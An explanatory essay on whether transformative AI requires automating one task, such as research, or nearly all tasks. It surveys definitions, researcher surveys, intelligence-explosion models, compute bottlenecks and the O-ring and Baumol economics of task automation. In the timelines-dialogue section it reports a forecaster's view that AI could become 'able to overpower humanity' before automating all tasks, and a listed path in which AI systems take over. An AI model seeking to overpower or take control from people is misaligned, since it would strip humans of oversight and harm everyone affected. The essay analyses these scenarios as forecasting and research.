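# Does transformative AI require automating one task or many, and what does the rarity of past transformations imply?

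## What the question asks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The agricultural revolution took people from hunting and gathering to settled farming. The industrial revolution brought mechanised manufacturing and economic growth that has continued since. Forecasts of when AI might cause a third change of this size depend on how quickly AI is improving and on how much human work forecasters think it must be able to do first. Some think one kind of work is enough, usually scientific research. Others think AI must master nearly every important kind, because the work it can't do would hold back the rest. A third group expects the change once AI can do a large share of human work.

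Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the term this meaning when he set out the priorities of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He wanted something broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. His basic definition depends only on a system's effect, not its abilities, so a system that lacks many human abilities still counts if it sets off the transition. Open Philanthropy later published a short note to stress how large a change it had in mind, because other people use "transformative" technologies and "4th industrial revolution" to mean something different.

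Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort uses of the word "transformative" into three levels. All involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change affects and how extreme it is. Narrowly transformative AI would alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. Transformative AI, the middle level, would affect most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and would raise productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI would change long-run measures of human progress and well-being as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

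Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore means the same as their "*radically* transformative AI." If a "transformative event" is a change on Karnofsky's scale, whatever its cause, then expecting AI to matter as much as electricity is not enough to count as expecting one.

### Definitions that contain the answer

A definition by effect leaves open what AI must be able to do, but many later definitions specify it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) define transformative AI as a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Their next sentence quotes Karnofsky's wording as though it were equivalent, but the two definitions can give different answers. If an AI system made discoveries that set off a new industrial revolution, but no machine could yet nurse a patient or rewire a house, the system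 would be transformative under Karnofsky's definition but not under Growiec and Prettner's. Adopting their definition therefore means assuming, before looking at any evidence, that transformative AI must automate every economically valuable task.

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ at least partly because forecasters define it differently. Growiec and Prettner list expected arrival years from several sources, ranging from 2027 to 2047. The 2033 entry comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that reviewed definitions of transformative AI, reports that Epoch defines it as AI that "if deployed widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution". The 2047 entry comes from a survey question about machines that outperform people at every task.

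Other authors tie transformative AI to the automation of many tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines it as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. Convergence Analysis defines the term by its effect but proposes judging whether transformative AI has arrived by whether AI "automates a large fraction of current tasks". It contrasts this with the "near-complete automation" that Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, suggests as the benchmark.

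Karnofsky also offers a second, more detailed definition, which any one of three conditions satisfies. AI could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other transformative technology. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Or a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition. This list is also not neutral, since it leaves no room for the claim that nearly everything must be automated first. However, Karnofsky presents it as a guess about the world. He thinks AI that meets one of the conditions would "likely (though not certainly)" have the effect in his first definition. It is useful to define transformative AI by its effect and treat every list of required abilities as a hypothesis, because evidence can refute a hypothesis but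 not a stipulated definition.

### The three views

The hypotheses are about tasks. A task is a unit of work that someone can give to a person or a machine, such as proving a theorem or unloading a lorry.

On the one-is-enough view, there is at least one sufficient task, meaning one whose automation would by itself bring about a transformative event. Most people who hold this view have research in mind, because its results affect everything else. Karnofsky imagines systems that analyse the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, and that speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. The view allows for tasks that are not sufficient, such as playing the board game Go. AI had already beaten a top professional at Go when Karnofsky wrote, and no economic upheaval followed. The view also allows for more than one sufficient task, and Karnofsky's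 mention of surveillance and weapons suggests several candidates.

The all-are-needed view starts from the fact that tasks depend on one another. A laboratory that can design a thousand drugs a day still has to wait for clinical trials. The trials are a weak link, meaning a task that remains slow or costly and so limits the output of everything that depends on it. If most of the economy works like this, automating one more task mainly shifts the bottleneck to another task, and a large change comes only when AI can do nearly every important task. Growiec and Prettner apply this reasoning to management. They argue that people make decisions orders of magnitude more slowly than machines could, so an economy that kept people involved in its decisions would grow far more slowly than one that did not.

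According to the large-share view, AI is transformative if and only if it automates many tasks, but it need not automate all of them. Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages and the definition by Gruetzemacher and colleagues are both versions of this view. Both set the threshold at half, which seems to be a convenient round number rather than one that anyone has derived. Anyone who holds this view must also specify whether the share is of jobs, wages or something else. Badly paid work could make up most of the world's jobs but much less than half of its wages, so an AI system that automated only that work would meet a threshold based on jobs and miss one based on wages. Karnofsky's condition joins the two measures with "and/or", which leaves the choice open.

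### The first task and the last task

The views imply different dates for transformation even when people agree on when AI will be able to do each task. Suppose a forecaster estimates, for every task, the year in which AI will first be able to do it as well and as cheaply as people. On the one-is-enough view, transformation comes in the earliest year among the sufficient tasks. On the all-are-needed view, it comes in the latest year among the required tasks. On the large-share view, it comes in the first year in which AI can do the chosen share of tasks.

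Take five tasks, and suppose that each has a 50% chance of automation by some given year. Suppose also that they are independent, so that automating one does not change the chance of automating another. The chance that AI can do none of the five by that year is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or 1 in 32. The chance that it can do at least one is the remaining 31 in 32, about 97%. The chance that it can do all five is again 1 in 32, about 3%. In general, for *n* independent tasks that each have probability *p*:

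- at least one: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ
- all of them: *p*ⁿ

A forecaster who thinks that automating any three of the five tasks would be enough arrives at exactly 50%. These forecasters all hold the same beliefs about each task.

The chance that at least one of the five tasks is automated reaches 50% when each task's probability is about 13%. The chance that all five are automated reaches 50% only when each task's probability is about 87%. This gap can also be measured in years. If AI has the same chance of mastering each remaining task every year, and each task has a 50% chance of being automated within 20 years, then the chance of automating at least one task reaches 50% in 4 years, and the chance of automating all five reaches 50% in 59 years. The gap widens with more tasks. With ten tasks at 50% each, the chance of automating at least one is 99.9% and the chance of automating all ten is 0.1%.

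The example is deliberately simple, and two of its assumptions exaggerate the contrast. It treats the same five tasks as both sufficient and required, but in practice the lists would differ. If only one task is sufficient and it is very hard, the first-task date is the date of that task, which may be late. The example also assumes that each task is automated independently. If a single advance in AI automates several tasks at once, the two dates get closer, and if all five tasks were always automated together, both probabilities would be 50%.

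These are also dates when AI *could* do the work. Convergence Analysis points out that developing transformative AI and transforming society are separate events, and the period of deployment between them may be short or long.

### How the wording moves the forecasts

In surveys of AI researchers, the forecast date depends heavily on the milestone. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. They avoided the term "transformative AI" and asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do a given percentage of the tasks that people then did for pay, at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent saw an even chance of reaching 50% of tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Going from 90% to 99% was thus expected to take as long as reaching 90%. The researchers interpreted 15 respondents'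 answers as "never" for 99% of tasks, compared with five for 50%. The survey can therefore support dates 40 years apart, depending on whether transformative AI is taken to require automating a large share of tasks (50%) or virtually all of them (99%).

Here the dates differ because the milestones differ. The surveys by the research group AI Impacts present a stranger case. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when unaided machines could accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions asked about feasibility and told respondents to ignore adoption. AI Impacts had put the same pair of questions to researchers in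 2016 and 2022, and the pooled forecasts reached a 50% chance in these years:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2138 figure matches the original report of the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation of labour 122 years away. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give 2136 in the journal version of the 2023 paper, but the difference is too small to matter.

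An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it. Yet the forecasts put the automation of all occupations some seventy years or more after the automation of all tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they note two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and respondents to the question about occupations had first considered particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon. Thinking through concrete cases may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. The form of the answer also mattered. Respondents who named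 a year for a fixed probability put an even chance of the all-tasks milestone 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who named a probability for fixed years.

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is weak evidence about AI and mostly reflects how surveys work, so the two years aren't reliable as the researchers' dates for two different views. The figures are also out of date, since AI Impacts has published a newer survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

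*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives more recent dates, from forecasts made in April and May and published in June. The panel forecast when a commercially available AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting. Without that assumption, the experts' even-chance date would be later, probably between 2050 and 2065. The milestone falls between the views because it covers every desk occupation but allows up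 to a tenth of the tasks in each to remain, and it leaves out physical work.

The same panel also forecast AI's effect directly, on a scale that ranks technologies by their impact on society. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture by 2040 and a further 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans, which makes 35% for something like a transformative event. Their answers on the capability milestone imply only about a 20% chance of reaching it by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average, which a few very confident panellists can raise, while the second rests on medians. Still, it suggests that at least some of these experts expect the transformation to arrive before AI can do nearly all desk work, let alone all work.

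Past transformations are relevant because they are the only observed cases of what forecasters are trying to predict. Forecasters can also use their low frequency as a base rate, or starting estimate, for how likely another one is. Their rarity may also help in choosing between the views, since one might expect transformations to be more common if a single advance could cause one than if many advances had to coincide.

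## The case that one capability is enough

People who say automating research would be enough mean different kinds of research. Some mean AI research, in which AI improves AI and the much better AI that results transforms the world. Others mean scientific and technological research in general, whose discoveries could transform the world even if AI stopped improving.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". His argument relies only on the machine's skill at designing machines, so a system with that skill and few others could start the same process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good in *The Economics of Recursive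 Self-Improvement* and reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or if the process runs short of some other input.

Karnofsky claims that AI would be transformative if it could do scientists' work. He means science in general, so the AI doesn't have to redesign itself. His argument rests on the link between technology and growth, since economists generally credit technological progress with most long-run growth in income per person (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*).

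People have done nearly all research so far, and training many more of them takes decades, whereas a developer can copy an AI researcher as many times as its computers allow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches experts at AI research for about today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would then grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

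### How AI research could feed on itself

In a report published by the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. Further progress would have to come from software, which here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and training methods. Software matters most for the speed of progress because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

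In this feedback loop, AI systems do research that makes AI software more efficient. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or better ones, who do more research. Diminishing returns slow the loop, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and each further improvement takes more work.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the contest with a toy model. Suppose the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling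 then takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, express the same contest in three equations, which they adapt from a standard model of economic growth:

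- software progress: dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)
- research input: R = L^α × C^(1−α)
- cognitive labour: L = d × S

S is the level of AI software, L is the thinking that AI systems put into research, C is the computing power, or compute, available for experiments, and a and d are constants. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and α measures how much research input depends on thinking rather than experiments.

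Substituting the second and third equations into the first, with C fixed, makes dS/dt proportional to S^(1 + λα − β). Dividing by S shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). As software improves, this rate rises if λα is larger than β and falls if λα is smaller. Davidson and Houlden define the returns to software research as *r* = λα/β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. *r* is the number of times software doubles each time the cumulative thinking put into research doubles.

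Eth and Davidson work through an example on each side of the threshold, assuming that the first doubling of software takes a month and ignoring duplicated effort. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before if *r* is 0.7, and 37% less time if *r* is 3.

| Doubling | Days if *r* = 0.7 | Days if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 7.6 |
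| Fifth | 100 | 4.8 |
| All five | 300 | 73 |

With *r* fixed at 3, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in about 81 days. That can't happen, because there is a limit to what software can do on a given set of chips. *r* must therefore fall as software approaches that limit. The distance to the limit is one of the largest unknowns in the argument.

In the column for 0.7, software improves about 32-fold in ten months, starting when AI is already good enough to replace AI researchers. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to a year of recent AI progress from all sources. Automating research could therefore be enough even without an accelerating loop, though such a loop would make its effect much more powerful. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues more generally that AI can progress rapidly without amplifying its own progress. It adds that when organisations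 share their improvements, the field as a whole can amplify its progress even if no single organisation could do so alone.

### Estimating the returns

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI estimated a median of 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjusted such figures to include gains the figures leave out. Their best guess was about 1 to 4, which they cut to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed compute. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming hardware stays fixed and people do nothing to prevent one.

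Davidson and Houlden also start from the figure for computer vision, and they adjust it in five steps:

| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Up, because more efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Up, for improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Down, because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
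| Down, because researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Down, because returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The result is only slightly above 1, and most of the adjustments are larger than that margin. Without the doubling for more capable models, for example, the result would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 to reflect the uncertainty, and they think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

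At Davidson and Houlden's median values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and *r* = 1.2), each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the last. Much of the speed comes from the initial jump in research labour. They assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, and they guess that this would make software progress about eight times faster. Software that had been doubling every three months would then double about every 11 days. They give a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

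Later work has narrowed the estimates somewhat. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else caused a slowdown, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop does not currently sustain itself. For it to do so, by their rough calculation, a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that since coding agents arrived, such a gain has made research about 9% more productive, and that this figure has been rising. Their estimate covers a period in which people still do part of the research, so it doesn't conflict with a value of *r* above 1 after full automation.

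### Bottlenecks inside research

AI researchers find out what works by running experiments, which require compute. Sceptics therefore argue that a vast supply of artificial researchers would soon be competing for the same chips. How serious this problem is depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. If the elasticity is below 1, adding more thinking alone can speed up research only up to a limit.

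Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models the speed of software progress as Y = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where C is compute, L is cognitive labor, and ρ equals 1 minus 1/elasticity of substitution between them. When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, the speed of progress has a ceiling. If C is 1, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows without limit, and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

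| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Maximum speed, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI drew on an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same elasticity applied to AI research, even unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about six times faster, and diminishing returns would then slow it down again. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which rules out any such ceiling.

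Forethought replies that figures from manufacturing are a poor guide. Economists typically estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer or faster.

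A further reply is that research needs experiments rather than chips as such, and when AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that their number stays fixed. Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against treating the largest experiments as strictly necessary, but it is weaker evidence that small ones would be enough, since the compute available for experiments of every other size was growing throughout.

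*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a first estimate of the elasticity from data on AI companies, and the result depends on this same point. In the baseline model, compute and labour substitute for each other easily. In a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to 0, so extra thinking would achieve almost nothing without extra chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed for the same reason: no one knows how well small experiments will predict what works at the largest scale.

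The bottleneck can also matter without imposing a hard ceiling. Even when the elasticity is 1, the returns, *r*, are proportional to α, the weight on thinking. A calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute about two-thirds of the weight and thinking the remaining third, which cuts *r* to a third of its size and puts it below 1.

Forethought concludes that the elasticity probably lies between 0.83 and 1. Compute would then matter little at first but could stop the process after a few orders of magnitude. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that training efficiency could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. The compute bottleneck is therefore more a limit on how far the loop could run than a reason to reject the idea of a loop.

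Research consists of many tasks, so compute is not the only possible weak link. Eth and Davidson's argument begins only when AI can do all of these tasks, from choosing questions to fixing bugs. So the one-is-enough view, applied to research, includes something like the all-are-needed view, but only for the tasks within research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as poor substitutes for one another. In its model, AI progress has to shrink the share of tasks that only people can do, as well as make AI cheaper to run on the others. Eth and Davidson note that human researchers could ease this bottleneck by moving to the tasks AI can't do. If AI could do 95% of the tasks and all human researchers moved to the other 5%, those tasks would get 20 times as much human effort as before. Chan and colleagues think that fast enough automation could overcome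 such bottlenecks, but they say there is no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

### From better AI to a changed world

An intelligence explosion inside a computer company would not yet be transformative. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with improving AI, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy, and warn that the narrow ones could advance rapidly without the broad ones. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously, accept that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

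The usual answer is that AI would go on to automate other research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a "technology explosion" leading to an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained acceleration in industrial growth. It estimates from American spending figures that labour accounts for about 70% of the cost of research and development, and uses that share as the weight on thinking, with equipment and physical work making up the rest. A thousandfold increase in thinking with no extra equipment would then raise research input about 126-fold, which is a large effect even after allowing for some duplication of effort. But the calculation again assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, and the gain would be much smaller if laboratories and factories limit progress.

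This step divides those who think automating research is enough for transformation from those who don't. It also affects forecasts that use a single task as a stand-in for transformation. The clearest example is the "Direct Approach", which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed in 2023. They chose scientific research as the transformative task and simplified it to writing high-quality research papers. They argued that a system that reliably produces good papers must also carry out the steps behind them, such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments.

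Their method estimates how much computation it would take to train a language model to do this:

1. A language model learns by predicting text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past models, show the loss falling towards a floor as models and their training data grow. The floor represents how unpredictable human writing is in itself.
2. The distance between the loss and the floor determines how much text a judge must read to tell the model's writing from a person's. Halving the distance roughly doubles the amount.
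3. The forecaster picks the length that matters. For a scientific paper this is perhaps 3,000 to 10,000 words. Human judges need more text than an ideal statistical test would, so the forecaster adjusts for that.
4. The scaling law then gives the amount of training computation at which a judge could no longer reliably tell the two apart over that length. Trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms give the date when developers could afford it.

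Barnett's central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 operations, using the algorithms of 2022. An early version of the forecast reached even odds in about 2041. He stressed that the method was speculative. He thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting, but that the existing alternatives were probably worse.

Barnett and Besiroglu describe the result as an upper bound on the difficulty of the task. If no judge can tell a model's papers from those of scientists, the model must be competent, because a judge could use any defect to identify it. But a model could do excellent research and still write recognisably like a machine, just as a chess program can win while playing unlike any human. Imitating scientists perfectly is therefore harder than doing science well. The bound holds only if scaling laws fitted to internet text also apply to scientific reasoning, and Barnett said that he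 had no data on that.

When readers objected that science requires observing the world as well as reading about it, Barnett agreed. He said the method was mainly meant to predict when language models could reason reliably over long stretches, and that such models might not have a large scientific or economic impact right away. The forecast assumes that transformative AI will follow once good artificial reasoners exist, an assumption he called questionable. Its dates are therefore best read as estimates of when AI will gain a capability that might be enough for transformation.

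### The 2023 timelines dialogue

In Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, three forecasters who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject tried to find out why they disagreed. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median estimate of 4 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave a median of 13 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40.

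Their views on AI research explain part of the gap. Kokotajlo thought that GPT-4, then the leading model, was not far from a system that could do the work of a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times human speed. With such a system, he said, his team might move about ten times faster. Cotra agreed that this was the strongest reason to expect dramatic change soon, but she thought the first systems that looked like engineers would speed up work by much less than ten times until companies had reorganized their work around them. Habryka, who moderated, added that faster engineers would not increase the supply of chips.

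Erdil doubted that AI could apply what it had learned in one setting to a very different one, and he expected this weakness to limit its effect on the economy and on AI research. Cotra shared his low expectations for the next few years, but she thought developers could train AI directly to be good at AI research, without waiting for it to learn new things as flexibly as people do. The view that one capability is enough depends on something like her position, because if AI can only become a good researcher by becoming good at nearly everything, it will not automate research much earlier than other work.

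A reader asked Kokotajlo what would happen between the automation of remote work and the wholesale transformation of the economy. He gave the order he thought most likely:

1. AI can do 99% of remote tasks.
2. AI is able to overpower humanity.
3. AI can do 99% of all tasks.
4. AI actually does 99% of all tasks.

He reasoned that overpowering humanity would probably require a general-purpose agent capable of original research, which implies that AI could already do remote work. It would probably not require robots good enough for every physical job, and certainly not actually replacing every worker. He expected the first three stages to arrive in the same year, perhaps the same month, and the last to take longer.

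If he is right, a transformative event could happen while people still do most of the world's physical work, which contradicts the view that all tasks must be automated first. The order in which he expects capabilities to arrive is less helpful for deciding whether transformation takes one task or many, because he expects that by the time AI could overpower anyone, it would already be able to do nearly all remote work, a large share of what people do for a living. He treats research as the capability that counts, but expects it to arrive along with many others.

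About a year later the participants looked back. Kokotajlo's median year for artificial general intelligence was still 2027. Cotra's timelines had become much shorter, close to those of a colleague who put himself midway between her original view and Kokotajlo's. Her main reason was that AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at computer tasks lasting a few hours. But she had also overestimated how much non-programmers would use AI, which was a reason for longer timelines. Erdil said that AI had become more useful than he expected, but that its ability to stay coherent and act independently over long periods was roughly on the trend he had foreseen. He did not cut his estimate by a factor of two or three. The gap had narrowed mostly because Cotra shortened her timelines, mainly in response to progress on software tasks, the kind of work closest to AI research.

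### More than one candidate

Tasks other than research might also be enough. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) lists about twenty ways AI might first become "a big deal". They include advanced robots in factories and homes, faster medical research, and automated AI research. The list also covers changes in how people find information and make decisions together, shifts in power such as much more centralised control of armies, and the risk that AI systems take over.

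Forethought sketches three paths to show how much the order matters. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes little until a breakthrough in automated AI research suddenly produces superintelligence, which is close to Good's picture. In a "turbocharged economy", AI takes on increasingly large tasks in many industries, research speeds up but still needs people, and an intelligence explosion comes later. On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people learn what is true and coordinate with one another before it can act independently on a large scale.

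Forethought thinks that people pay too much attention to the silent path. Technologies rarely improve in large jumps, so AI systems too weak to set off an explosion should already be able to change a great deal. A sceptic could reply that AI research could move too quickly for these weaker systems to spread, which Forethought considers possible but not very likely.

A longer list of candidates makes it more likely that at least one will be transformative, which supports the one-is-enough view. If ten candidates each had an independent 10% chance of causing a transformative event by some date, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%. But the candidates are far from independent, since most rely on the same general progress in AI, and many would not be transformative in the sense used here. Forethought compares the most far-reaching changes in how people reason and coordinate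 to literacy, computers or liberal democracy, and computers, at least, have so far been less transformative than the industrial revolution. The "turbocharged economy" is large enough to qualify, but it involves AI doing many kinds of work across many industries, as expected under the large-share view.

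## The case that nearly all tasks are needed

Some people think AI must master nearly every important task to be transformative. They accept that it could become extremely good at some tasks, but argue that this would add little to total output while the others stay slow. Economists developed this argument long before they applied it to AI.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production as a set of tasks in which a mistake in any one can spoil the product, so the qualities of the tasks multiply. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 after a single seal, an O-ring, failed. If a product takes ten tasks and workers get each one right 95% of the time, all ten go right about 60% of the time. Improving every task to 99% would raise that figure to about 90%. If instead a machine did one task perfectly and nothing else changed, the figure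 would rise only to 63%, which is the most that improving a single task could achieve.

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol described a related effect that works through prices. When one sector becomes more productive, wages tend to rise everywhere, because employers compete for the same workers. Sectors that haven't become more productive must pay the higher wages too, so their products become relatively expensive. A Schubert string quartet, the usual example, still takes four players as long to perform as it ever did. If people go on buying such things, the slow sectors take up a growing share of spending and pull down the growth of the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Meanwhile, sectors that do become more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Machines made farms far more productive, and agriculture's share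 fell towards zero, so further improvements in farming now matter much less.

### Adding up the tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, bring these ideas to AI. They treat it as the latest stage of a process at least 200 years old, in which machines have taken over one task after another. To combine the tasks they use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, the same kind that Forethought used for thinking and compute in AI research. With *n* equally important tasks, it is:

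- Y = [(X₁^ρ + X₂^ρ + … + Xₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)
- ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is total output, X₁ is how much of the first task is done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. As in Forethought's version, ρ is negative when σ is below 1, so the term for a plentiful task is close to zero and doing more of that task adds almost nothing to output. In the limit where σ is 0, tasks can't replace one another at all, and output equals the amount of the scarcest task.

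Suppose people do all the work at first, spread evenly across tasks, and every X is 1, so output is also 1. Machines then take over half the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them, and the freed workers move to the other half. Each remaining task now has twice as many workers, so its X is 2. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so each automated task adds nothing to the sum and each remaining task adds ½. The average over all tasks is therefore ¼, and output is 4.

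In general, when machines take over a share *f* of the tasks on these terms, output rises to [1/(1 − *f*)]^(1/(1 − σ)) times its original level, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This multiple is 1/(1 − *f*)² when σ is 0.5 and 1/(1 − *f*) when no substitution is possible.

| Share of tasks automated | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.3 | Output, no substitution |
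|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 27 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 720 | 100 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

If the economy consisted of a hundred such tasks, a machine that did unlimited amounts of one of them for free would raise output by 1% or 2%. Automating one ordinary task is therefore far from enough to transform the economy. Research could be an exception, since it affects all the other tasks.

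Automating the last tasks raises output the most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating the first nine tasks out of a hundred raises output by about 21%, while automating nine more after the first ninety multiplies it by a hundred. Once ninety tasks are automated, all workers are spread across the remaining ten, so automating one of them frees a tenth of the workforce to help with the rest.

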